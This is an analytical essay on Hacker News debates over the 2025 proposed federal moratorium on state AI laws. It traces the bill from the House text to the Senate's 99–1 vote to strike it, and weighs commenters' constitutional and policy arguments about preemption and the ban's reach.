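# Hacker News on the proposed state AI-law moratorium and America's AI Action Plan, 2025

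## The proposed ban, the Senate vote and the Hacker News threads

In May 2025 Republicans in the US House of Representatives wrote a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states, counties and cities from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and President Donald Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later. On 23 July the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", its policy programme for AI.

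Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and technology workers, argued about these events as they happened. They disagreed over preemption (whether federal law should override state law) and deregulation (whether any government should regulate AI at this stage).

*Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that members of Congress had introduced scores of AI bills but made little headway, while half the states had enacted laws on deepfakes (fabricated audio, images or video) in political campaigns. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) reported 1,064 AI-related bills in that year's state sessions. AI companies complained about having to obey a patchwork of differing state laws. At a Senate hearing in early May, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate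 Commerce Committee, asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about a ten-year "learning period" on state regulation. Altman said he was not sure what that meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. The House text of the proposed ban appeared within days.

### From the House text to the Senate vote

The draft is stamped 3 p.m. on Sunday 11 May. The House Energy and Commerce Committee released it late that day, and by Monday AI safety advocates and critics of the big technology companies were attacking it, according to Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*. Section 43201 of the committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) opens by giving the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. The moratorium, two subsections later, provides that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation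 regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment, with listed exceptions. An automated decision system is, roughly, software whose score or recommendation influences or replaces a human decision.

Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Jedidiah Bracy, an editor at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that federal moratoriums are rare. He said earlier ones mostly concerned a specific technology that the federal government already regulated, such as commercial drones.

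Axios (2025) reported on 14 May that the committee had approved the part of the bill containing the moratorium by 29 votes to 24. Before the full House voted, Republicans changed the wording so that the ban applied to state laws restricting AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium removed, but the House Rules Committee rejected her attempt. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. That margin is poor evidence of members' views on AI, because the debate was much more about taxes and spending.

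The choice of a budget bill mattered because a reconciliation bill, which puts a budget resolution into effect, can pass the Senate by simple majority. Opponents can hold up an ordinary bill by refusing to end debate, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome them. But reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, part of the law on congressional budgeting, which lets any senator object to a provision that has no real bearing on spending or revenue. The chair rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's non-partisan adviser on procedure. If the provision breaks the rule, keeping it in the bill takes 60 votes.

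Senators apply these budget rules strictly. On the last morning of debate, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, objected to three lines on the first page of the pending text. The chair agreed, and the bill's title was removed, according to the log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Earlier that night, 54 senators had voted to waive the budget law for an amendment on teachers' taxes, six fewer than needed.

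In May, in the Hacker News thread *GOP sneaks decade-long AI regulation ban into spending bill*, BXlnt2EachOther asked whether the ban was likely to make it past the "Byrd bath", the nickname for this review. The commenter had noticed that the drafters had paired the ban with the $500 million fund, and had checked a few news articles but found no mention of the problem. Nobody in the thread took up the question. But Accounting Today had already judged the language unlikely to meet the Senate's standard, and by 16 May John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had told Brown and O'Brien that the ban "sounds to me like a policy change" and would probably not get through.

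Cruz got around the problem by making the ban a condition of federal funding. His committee released its first version on 5 June, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. He attached the moratorium, now called a "temporary pause", to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion for extending internet access. The bill would add $500 million to BEAD, and only states that did not enforce their AI laws would be eligible for the new money. (The House's separate $500 million was for the Commerce Department's own computers.) The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that this version did not violate the Byrd Rule, according to Built In's *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation*. So the answer to BXlnt2EachOther's question was yes, but for a rather different provision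 from the one in the May thread.

Supporters and opponents disagreed about how much money a state could lose by defying the moratorium. MultiState reported that MacDonough asked the committee to clarify whether the condition applied only to the new $500 million or to the whole $42 billion. In late June Cruz released revised language that he said covered only the $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* that the text still put the full $42 billion at stake and would therefore probably amount to a nationwide moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, read it much the same way. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explained that a state that accepted any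 of the new funding risked forfeiting its entire share of the old. Cantwell and the Center both opposed the ban, which gave them a reason to read the text broadly. It never became law, so no court had to decide who was right.

By then the opposition had spread well beyond Democrats. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states against the proposal. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) listed Altman, the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as supporters. The article appeared on the technology news site TechCrunch on 27 June, when the provision had cleared its procedural review and senators were negotiating over it again.

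Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children's safety laws and her state's ELVIS Act, which guards artists' voices against misuse by AI. Over the last weekend of June, the two agreed to cut the pause from ten years to five and to exempt certain kinds of state law, provided the laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected on 30 June that states arguably still could not enforce the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. The IAPP reported that Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post.

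Blackburn dropped the deal the same day. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states' protections. By the end of 30 June she was a lead sponsor of an amendment to strike the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

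The amendment came up in a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators vote on one amendment after another to a reconciliation bill. Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July. Voting began five minutes later, and by 4:24 the amendment had passed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, against it. The tally overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz, who had spent a month trying to pass it, voted to strike it, as *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (Tene, 2025) pointed out.

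The Senate passed the bill at 12:02 p.m. by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on 4 July without the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee where the ban began, said he would keep working towards preemption.

### How Hacker News works

Hacker News is run by Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. Anyone with an account can submit a link, usually under the article's own headline, and other readers' upvotes give it points. Recent stories with many points rise to the front page. Points measure interest more than agreement, since readers may upvote an article about the moratorium because they find the moratorium alarming or because the discussion underneath is good.

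Each story has a comment thread beneath it. Replies are indented under the comments they answer, so a thread branches into many small conversations, some of them only distantly related to the article. One branch of the Ars Technica thread, for example, is about whether the Confederate constitution let states abolish slavery. Readers vote on comments too, but the site does not show the scores of other people's comments. Users with enough standing can also downvote a comment, which fades its text and moves it lower on the page.

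Users can also take the stronger measure of flagging a story or comment that they think breaks the site's rules, and enough flags remove it from ordinary view. In the Ars Technica thread, a reply by exe34 to a supporter of the ban now shows only the word "[flagged]". In a June thread, paulvnickerson, who backed the moratorium on national-security grounds, complained that people flag opinions like his because they disagree with them. His comment stayed up and drew several replies, so readers can't check his claim from the thread itself.

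When two users submit the same news, someone usually posts "[dupe]" with a link to the other thread. The site's moderator, dang, has explained that duplicate submissions split the discussion and that the moderators would rather merge the comments. So a single thread may hold only part of what readers wrote about a story.

### The threads

Five of the threads concern the moratorium. The Ars Technica thread has about a hundred comments. A smaller one, *Republicans push for a decadelong ban on states regulating AI*, had started by 14 May in response to an article in The Verge. The third May thread, *Behind Silicon Valley and the GOP's campaign to ban state AI laws*, is about a piece from Blood in the Machine, a newsletter critical of the technology industry.

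The other two threads both link to the TechCrunch article of 27 June. wslh (2025) submitted it under a shortened headline, *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*. rntn used the full one, *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade. Here's what it means*, and got a single comment. The user ChrisArchitect marked wslh's thread as a duplicate of item 44406186. Hacker News numbers its items in order of creation, so that thread is older than wslh's, which is item 44423285. Anyone who wants the full late-June discussion would need to read the older thread too.

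In July, joelburget (2025) linked to the government's page for the plan in *US AI Action Plan*, and readers left 670 comments within five days.

Mirror sites have copies of all these threads, and each score below is from the day the thread was copied.

| Source article | Submitted by | Month in 2025 | Points | Age of thread when copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Jtsummers | May | 117 | 8 months |
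| The Verge | flornt | May | 10 | 5 hours |
| Blood in the Machine | spenvo | May | 115 | 8 months |
| TechCrunch | wslh | June | 23 | 7 months |
| TechCrunch | rntn | June | 3 | 7 months |
| White House | joelburget | July | 424 | 5 days |

Scores can vary with the day a thread was copied. Another copy of wslh's thread shows 8 points and no comments, and the Verge thread was only five hours old when it was copied at 10 points, so it may have gone higher. Even so, the five moratorium threads total 268 points, well short of the Action Plan's 424.

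People commenting in May were arguing about the House's outright ban. The late-June threads linked to an article about Cruz's broadband condition, but several commenters still argued as if the proposal had not changed.

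## May Congress stop states from regulating AI, and should it?

### The Commerce Clause and the Tenth Amendment

In the Ars Technica thread, cmeacham98 asked lawyers whether the House ban was "even legal in the first place", and suggested it breached the Tenth Amendment. That amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

pfdietz answered that AI regulation arguably falls under the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. twoodfin was more emphatic: the ban had nothing to do with the Tenth Amendment and was "a straightforward declaration of Commerce Clause authority". jandrewrogers thought almost everything now falls under the clause by default, because of Wickard v. Filburn, the 1942 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm. The current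 Court seemed sceptical of so broad a reading, jandrewrogers added, but might never change it.

In the Blood in the Machine thread, recursivecaveat gave an example of how easily Congress can satisfy the Commerce Clause. After the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, Congress only had to add that the gun must have been sold across a state line at some point. House Republicans made a similar change in May when they limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce". Like pfdietz, lawyers who have written about the moratorium start with the Commerce Clause. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* quotes a commentary that rests preemption mainly on that clause, and cites Gonzales v. Raich, the 2005 decision that let Congress ban home-grown marijuana even where a state allowed it.

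A month later, in the TechCrunch thread, derekp7 asked whether the clause would override state AI laws automatically. Courts sometimes strike down state laws on this ground even when Congress hasn't legislated, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. They once struck down an Illinois rule requiring a particular kind of mudflap on lorries. But the law's burden on interstate trade has to be excessive relative to its local benefits, and twoodfin had already remarked that the current Supreme Court showed no sign of reviving the doctrine. Congress would therefore have to pass a law to override state AI laws.

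Gormo raised a different problem, the anti-commandeering doctrine, which is drawn from the Tenth Amendment and bars Congress from giving orders to state governments. Gormo accepted that Congress could override a state that restricted AI as a commercial service, but did not see how Congress could stop a state from adding AI provisions to its existing rules for insurance companies. int_19h replied that courts read "interstate commerce" so broadly that it almost certainly covered the ban.

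That reply doesn't answer Gormo's objection. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. Congress plainly has power over the gambling business, but it had used that power to tell state legislatures what they could not enact. The Court compared this to posting federal officers in state chambers to stop legislators from voting. The law's defenders said it only forbade action and did not compel any, but the Court called that distinction "empty".

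Under Murphy, a valid preemption law must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must regulate private people or companies rather than the states. The Commerce Clause satisfies only the first requirement. So twoodfin was wrong to dismiss the Tenth Amendment, but that doesn't mean the moratorium would have failed.

In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs, then a third-year student at Yale Law School, argues that the House text's wording does not decide whether it is valid under Murphy. The text looks like what Murphy forbids because it is worded as an order to the states. But the Airline Deregulation Act is worded that way too, saying that a state may not enact or enforce laws on airline prices and routes. The Court in Murphy treated that act as valid because in substance it gives airlines a right to operate free of those laws. Riggs reads the moratorium in the same way, as a right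 not to be subject to certain state AI laws.

The rule against authorising sports betting can't be defended the same way. It stopped states from lifting their own bans but did not impose a federal ban on bookmakers, so it gave private parties no rights or duties. The moratorium would have freed companies from state restrictions, which makes it more like the airline act.

Some commentators also argued that Congress cannot preempt state law without replacing it with federal rules. Riggs replies that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for that reason. Riggs then imagines a valid federal law that sets drug labelling rules and overrides state ones. If Congress later repealed the federal rules but kept the override, Riggs argues, the states would be under no greater command than before. Riggs thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea,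 but argues that Congress has the power to enact it.

Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* takes the other side. It compares the ban with the 1998 federal moratorium on internet taxes, which was much narrower and at first lasted three years. According to the article, some scholars believe even that moratorium would fail under Murphy, so a ten-year ban on a vast and ill-defined subject would be more vulnerable. The comparison shows that the law is unsettled, but the Murphy test doesn't depend on a ban's length or breadth, and Riggs's account of the test seems better for laws that restrict companies.

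It works less well for laws that restrict the state itself. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) included state rules on government's own use of AI among the laws the moratorium might void. A ban on enforcing those rules would tell a state how to run its own agencies, and it is hard to name a private person whose rights the ban would protect. cmeacham98's "surely" was too strong for the moratorium as a whole, but the Tenth Amendment objection has force here.

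### Conditions on federal money

mjparrott defended the House text as something else entirely: "federal government making rules about how federal money can be spent". States could raise their own taxes and spend them as they liked, the argument went, but if they wanted federal funding they had to accept federal rules. ceejayoz called this "an outright lie" and quoted the provision, which applied to every state whether or not it took any money.

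ceejayoz was right about the text, if harsh about the motive. In another branch of the thread, ceejayoz had already explained how a genuine spending condition works, citing South Dakota v. Dole, a 1987 case about the drinking age. States may let people drink before they are 21, but the federal government can then withhold some of their highway money. cmdli made much the same point and concluded that Congress could not copy the method for AI, because it was not giving the states large sums for AI.

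Cruz got around that in June by tying the moratorium to broadband money. As a result, mjparrott's description, which was wrong in May, fit the Senate bill a few weeks later. The change also weakened Gormo's objection, because a state that can refuse the money isn't being ordered to comply.

This method also has limits. Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* cites National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius, the 2012 case on the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Supreme Court held that a funding condition is unconstitutional when a state has no real choice but to accept it. The Medicaid law put all of a state's existing Medicaid money at risk, compared with about 5 per cent of its highway money under the drinking-age law.

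This is why the dispute over the reach of Cruz's condition mattered. A state could turn down a share of the new $500 million and carry on much as before. If refusing had also cost it broadband money it was already counting on, it could have argued that the case was closer to Sebelius. That argument might still have failed, because Medicaid takes up far more of a state's budget than broadband does. The Court in Dole also suggested that a condition should relate to the programme it is attached to, and a state's deepfake law has little to do with broadband.

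### The states' rights charge

Far more commenters accused Republicans of hypocrisy than discussed the case law. Republicans have long argued that the federal government should leave more decisions to the states. "When a state bans books, it's freedom," taylodl wrote in the Verge thread. "When a state wants to regulate AI, it's tyranny." ndiddy guessed that the party cared about states' rights only when it was not getting money from technology lobbyists. In the Blood in the Machine thread, mixologist asked how people who wanted to let states decide on women's health could refuse to let them decide on AI.

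Several replies to mixologist denied any inconsistency, saying that the principle had never been sincere. immibis argued that opponents of abortion made it a state matter because they could not get a federal ban, and would seek one once they had the votes. In the Ars Technica thread, tdb7893 traced the pattern back to the slave states, which led to a long exchange with drewbug over what the Confederate constitution required. None of this bears on whether the moratorium was a good idea, since an inconsistent party can still be right about AI.

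briandear accepted the charge and extended it to everyone. Democrats who had wanted national vaccine mandates, and who defended federal influence over schools, now wanted to leave AI to the states. They support strong central government until they lose their majority in Washington, briandear wrote, and Republicans do the reverse. Complaints about putting the ban in a budget bill got the same treatment: briandear thought an AI law should go through the normal process, but noted that Democrats had used reconciliation for Obamacare.

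Spivak replied that briandear was "inventing a hypocrisy that doesn't really exist", because nobody wants to settle every issue at one level of government. Spivak argued that vaccination is a federal matter because viruses spread across state borders, and that abortion is too because a pregnant woman who has an emergency while travelling needs care wherever she is. AI can be left to the states, on the same reasoning, because a state can contain it, much as some states restrict pornography within their borders regardless of where it is hosted.

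briandear's position was closer to Spivak's than it sounded, because briandear also wanted to leave AI to the states until there was an "interstate commerce nexus", and gave data centres and the internet as examples. Nearly all commercial AI uses one or the other, so this exception covers almost everything. Spivak's comparison works only if a state can control what happens inside its borders without changing what people elsewhere receive. Whether it can depends on the law. A state can require employers within its borders to tell applicants when software has screened them, with little effect on people in other states. A rule about how a company trains its model is harder to confine, because the company usually sells the same model everywhere.

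The charge was too sweeping as a description of the Republican Party, though it fits the members who drafted and defended the ban much better. According to The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), the Republicans who broke with their colleagues over the moratorium complained, among other things, that it infringed the rights of state governments. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it.

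### One national rule or fifty

daft_pink made the fullest case for preemption in the Ars Technica thread. The United States has 50 states, roughly 3,000 counties, 19,500 municipalities and 16,500 townships, and Congress did not want start-ups to face some 40,000 lawmaking bodies while the technology was in its infancy. One small place might outlaw a product and so affect the whole country. Congress had preempted state law on air travel, railways, banking, medical devices and much else, daft_pink added, without creating "a dystopian world where rules don't exist".

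daft_pink's arithmetic is right, but the 40,000 bodies are those that could pass a law, and very few of them had. Blackburn wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* that more than two dozen states had enacted AI safeguards in the past year. About 39,000 of the bodies are local, and a state can overrule its own towns and counties without help from Congress. tristan957 noted in the June thread that Texas had just done so for AI. That leaves 50 states, which is still a real problem for a small company but a much less alarming one.

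The other industries on daft_pink's list are good evidence that Congress can preempt state law, but they give little reason to do it the way the moratorium would. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, observe that Congress has repeatedly had to decide "whether, and how" to preempt state authority over a new technology. When it does preempt state law, it ordinarily brings in rules of its own, as Riggs acknowledges. Airlines, for example, are free of state control over their fares but are still federally regulated. Internet taxation is the item on the list most like the moratorium, because Congress told states to hold off and didn't impose a federal tax instead.

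paulryanrogers pressed this point against firesteelrain, the most persistent defender of preemption in the Blood in the Machine thread. firesteelrain wanted federal agencies to regulate AI, perhaps using some of California's laws as a model, and saw the ban as the first of two steps: stop the patchwork, then put the right agency in charge. If Republicans had wanted to harmonise the rules, paulryanrogers answered, they would have written federal ones "instead of just banning states from doing anything". firesteelrain conceded that the missing federal policy was "a valid criticism" and promised to ask the congressman's office what the plan was, but never reported back in the thread.

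This was the best argument against the moratorium in the threads. Companies benefit most when a national rule replaces the state ones, but the House text would have suspended state enforcement for ten years without committing Congress to write any rule. Supporters could still defend a pause for its own sake, but they would be arguing for less regulation, which has little to do with the patchwork of state laws.

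Some commenters worried more about California than about the number of states regulating AI. AuryGlenz called California "seemingly intent on smothering our AI industry in its crib". linkregister pointed out that OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and that Waymo's driverless cars seemed to be running smoothly there. AuryGlenz said the danger was in what California's lawmakers had been proposing. linkregister replied that ruinous bills can be found in any legislature in any period, and that they matter only when they have meaningful support. The exchange ended without AuryGlenz naming a bill.

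AuryGlenz also suggested that Republicans would be smarter to let California go ahead, since the money would move to friendlier states. This is close to int_19h's argument against the moratorium, that states are supposed to be "laboratories of democracy" and that if one state's rules prove too heavy, others can lure its companies away. After the vote, Blackburn described the same process, in which states respond quickly to a new problem and Congress can later choose the best of their approaches as a national standard.

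California's size is a problem for the laboratory argument. Companies can't easily give up Californian customers, so they may follow the state's rules everywhere, and people in other states then live under laws they had no vote on. sershe called this California's "veto power". Spivak opposed the moratorium but also wanted a way to protect states' autonomy while stopping large states from in effect writing laws for their neighbours. Nobody in the threads had one. But the problem comes from laws that change a product for the whole country, and a ban on those would be far narrower than the moratorium the House passed.

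briandear's worry was about which state's law would apply at all. If a program runs in a Virginia data centre, is a user somewhere else subject to Virginia's AI laws? If a state made it a crime to possess an AI app, would someone be guilty of possessing one stored on a distant server? Could a California company get round a California ban by having an employee in Nevada do the work? These are good questions for a legislature. Congress could answer them by saying whose law governs a transaction, though, and would not have to stop every state from enforcing its own.

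In the June thread, paulvnickerson argued on national security grounds that American companies would fall behind China, which has a single AI strategy, if they had to deal with 50 sets of rules. Eventually, the commenter warned, everyone would be using Chinese models that follow the Communist Party's line. The argument had powerful backers. Cruz's committee put "Beating China" in the title of its factsheet on the proposal, according to Obsolete, and American Edge, a lobbying group funded largely by Meta, ran ads in which a manufacturer warned against letting China get the upper hand.

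throwworhtthrow replied that AI companies already obey several regulatory regimes and that Chinese companies are not exempt from them. If a few states became stricter, American companies would probably find it easier to comply than foreign ones would. For sales inside the United States this is persuasive, because a Chinese company with customers in California has to obey California law too. It doesn't deal with the research a Chinese company does at home, where no American state can slow it down. And throwworhtthrow's examples were Facebook and Google, which can afford lawyers in every state. daft_pink had been worried about start-ups.

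Other replies questioned the premise. kelseyfrog observed that almost any issue can be turned into one of national security, and asked how to decide when that justifies a loss of freedom. bgwalter pointed out that the government could block Chinese companies and the military could train its own models on whatever it liked. paulvnickerson did not reply with an example of a state law that had delayed an American model, and without one it is hard to tell how much the moratorium would have helped.

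### The Senate vote

Searches found no readable copy of a Hacker News thread on the 1 July vote, so it is unknown how the site's readers reacted.

Outside Hacker News, people disagreed about what the vote meant. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, said that Republican leaders had arranged it to reunite their senators after Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz. He said they wanted a unanimous vote so that nobody would take it as a measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium, but Tillis dissented. Chilson called the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) records that Congress later declined to pass a similar moratorium in a defence bill, so the opposition did not depend on the leaders' manoeuvring that night.

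The amendment's two main sponsors also didn't want to leave AI to the states permanently. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work together on a national framework. Blackburn defended the states' right to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation", such as her own children's safety bill. In May, paulryanrogers had taken much the same position, that Congress could override the states once it had written its own rules.

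## What the ban would have covered, and who would have gained

### The definition and the exceptions

The ban's effect on state power depended on one broad definition and a list of exceptions. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives passed in May defined an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The process also had to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that materially influences or replaces a human decision. A spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by a statistical formula could qualify, though few people would call it AI.

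States could still have enforced:

- laws whose main purpose and effect is to help people adopt AI, for example by simplifying permits
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a "generally applicable law" imposes it in the same way on comparable systems that are not AI
- laws whose fees are reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable systems
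- provisions whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

The drafting leaves some doubt about whether the ban would have covered generally applicable laws. In the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an "and" joins the first three items in the list of exemptions. Read literally, a state law would have to meet all three conditions to be exempt, and an ordinary consumer protection law would fail because its purpose is not to promote AI. A comparative print from the U.S. Congress shows that the House reworked this list after committee but kept the "and".

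Frazier and Thierer (2025) treat each item as a separate exception in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Both supported the ban, but Zweifel-Keegan's *Policy analysis* for the IAPP reads the committee's draft in much the same way. The drafters probably intended this reading, because the words about generally applicable laws would have almost no effect if taken literally. If so, some of the commenters' fears were too broad and others were accurate.

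### The commenters' test cases

In the Ars Technica thread, henning expected readers to ask whether the definition covered the controller in an espresso machine, rice cooker, pacemaker or cochlear implant. magicalist replied "Almost certainly yes" and quoted the definition.

That was too confident about the espresso machine. Its controller measures how far the water is from the right temperature and adjusts the heater by a fixed formula, which doesn't come from machine learning or data analysis. The bill's separate definition of AI comes closer to covering it. That definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, is taken from an existing federal statute and includes machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. On a loose reading, keeping water hot involves such decisions. A pacemaker that classifies heart rhythms with a statistical model would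 fit either definition better.

But a device could have met one of the ban's definitions and still had to obey most state laws, because the ban made an exception for generally applicable laws. An electrical safety rule, for example, applies to coffee machines with and without AI, so it would have stayed in force. unsnap_biceps feared that companies could "say some magic words and remove all regulation", but the exception would have prevented that.

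DebtDeflation imagined a bank whose loan software has a rule rejecting every applicant who isn't white, and asked whether the moratorium would stop the state from acting. tantalor said no, because other laws already prohibit discrimination whether or not a computer is involved. The moratorium's text supports tantalor, since a state law against racial discrimination in lending is generally applicable, and the moratorium did not affect federal discrimination law.

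hiatus then asked how anyone could prove discrimination without auditing the software, and pointed to a New York law of 2021 that requires bias audits of AI hiring tools. That law would have gone, because it puts a requirement on automated tools in particular. The New York Law Journal (2025) likewise included laws meant to mitigate bias among those the moratorium would have preempted. AbrahamParangi answered that a rejected applicant could sue and get the evidence in discovery, when each side has to hand over documents. "Oh cool all I have to do is go sue a giant bank," dymk replied. The sarcasm is fair. An applicant sees one refusal and has little reason to suspect a pattern, whereas an audit compares the results for many applicants. The bank would still have been breaking the law, but it would have been less likely to get caught.

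juansebastianl was worried about health insurance. Hospitals and doctors faced a surge of denials, probably produced with AI, and states were responding with "basic safeguards" such as keeping a human involved in the decision. The moratorium would have blocked safeguards that a state wrote as rules for AI. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) gives the example of a California bill that would make insurers report when they use AI to deny care. A state could probably still have required a doctor to approve every denial, whether a clerk or a program had proposed it. juansebastianl was right about the laws states were writing, but states would have had other ways to protect patients.

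hn_acker made a much broader claim, that the ban would make the California Consumer Privacy Act unenforceable, along with state rules on automated age checks and content moderation. This is mostly wrong about the privacy act. Frazier and Thierer point out that such laws apply to a business because of its revenue or the amount of data it handles, whatever technology it uses. Zweifel-Keegan also expected most of these laws to survive. But 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws, and the majority of those contained provisions specifically on automated decisions, which would have gone. California's privacy agency told Congress that residents could lose their right to opt out of such decisions. And Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, warned in The Markup that courts might not read the exception as protecting privacy law at all.

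The ban's effect on age-check laws would have depended on how each state wrote them. A law requiring a website to keep children off would probably have survived if the site could check ages by any method, but a law setting how accurately software must guess a visitor's age from a photograph would not have.

In a June thread, fasthands9 wondered about professional licences, such as those for writing prescriptions, and thought states could still require them. They could, because a licence rule controls who may do a job, whether or not that person uses AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs containing AI fabrications without needing an AI law. The ban could have blocked state rules written only for AI, such as Utah's privacy requirements for mental health chatbots.

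conartist6 asked in the Blood in the Machine thread whether anyone could now release "an indiscriminate murder drone" and avoid punishment by calling it AI. The answer is no, since murder laws are general and the House also exempted criminal provisions. xg15 compared the ban to an "accountability sink", an organisation arranged so that nobody is responsible for a certain kind of problem. That is a better description of what would have happened with the bank. Its legal duty would have remained, but the state could no longer have made it check its software.

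### Writing a law that doesn't mention AI

tantalor thought states could get round the ban easily, because AI had no legal definition. Instead of banning AI facial recognition in public places, a state could ban all computerised facial recognition. Instead of requiring bias audits for automated hiring software, it could require them for all hiring software. Smeevy objected that the wider law would still cover automated software and so still break the ban. tantalor answered with an analogy: if Congress forbids laws about horses, a state can regulate shoes for "odd-toed ungulates".

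tantalor was wrong about the definition, but Smeevy was wrong about the exception, because a general law may apply to AI as long as it treats comparable systems the same way. Frazier and Thierer even advised states to write technology-neutral laws, which is close to what tantalor proposed.

The method fails when no comparable system exists. All modern facial recognition software relies on machine learning or statistical modelling, so a ban on the wider category would still affect only the systems the moratorium protects. Frazier and Thierer's own example has this flaw. They suggest that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its law for "all automated decision-making systems" that lenders use, but the moratorium names those systems too. tantalor's audit law would be safer if it also covered tests that people mark by hand.

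A court might also look past the wording. nabakin predicted that judges would not put up with "semantic games", and tantalor called that phrase a euphemism for "the entire practice of law". Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, suggests that neither could have been sure how a court would rule. For example, Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans unauthorised copies of an artist's voice by any technology, but legislators plainly passed it because of AI. Bullock says four specialists might give four different answers on whether such a law is generally applicable.

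By the end of June the method looked even weaker, because Cruz and Blackburn's compromise added a test of "undue or disproportionate burden". A law covering a broader category than AI would do badly under this test if nearly everything in that category were AI. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) expected lawsuits over the phrase and thought some laws on facial recognition and data protection might lose their exemption.

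The House's later exemption for criminal provisions gave states another way to avoid the ban. A state could have made skipping a bias audit a minor crime, but it would then have had to prosecute offenders, and the exemption might not have protected civil fines for the same offence.

### Citizens, companies and governments

The longest argument about deregulation in the Ars Technica thread began with a comment on self-driving vehicles. mikeweiss wanted new rules for them, such as requiring them to give way to public buses. daft_pink correctly noted elsewhere in the thread that existing right-of-way laws would still apply, but the moratorium would have blocked a special rule for automated vehicles.

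munificent called the provision "a straight transfer of power from individual citizens to AI corporations". sershe agreed that corporations would gain but thought citizens would too, at the expense of "governments and bureaucracies". Regulators, in sershe's view, mostly stop things from happening, and the examples were housing, new medicines and wind farms. Jtsummers objected that citizens would lose the right to regulate AI through their state or town. sershe replied that "distant citizen proxies" hold that right, and that in a state with one dominant party they can do what they or the loudest activists want.

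The two then argued about accountability. munificent said that government combines the will of its citizens because they can vote, but that the public doesn't get to vote for Meta's chief executive. sershe answered that a person can at least stop paying Meta or Amazon, but is "a forced customer of a bureaucracy" such as the Food and Drug Administration. sershe added that officials can ignore voters on issues most of them consider minor.

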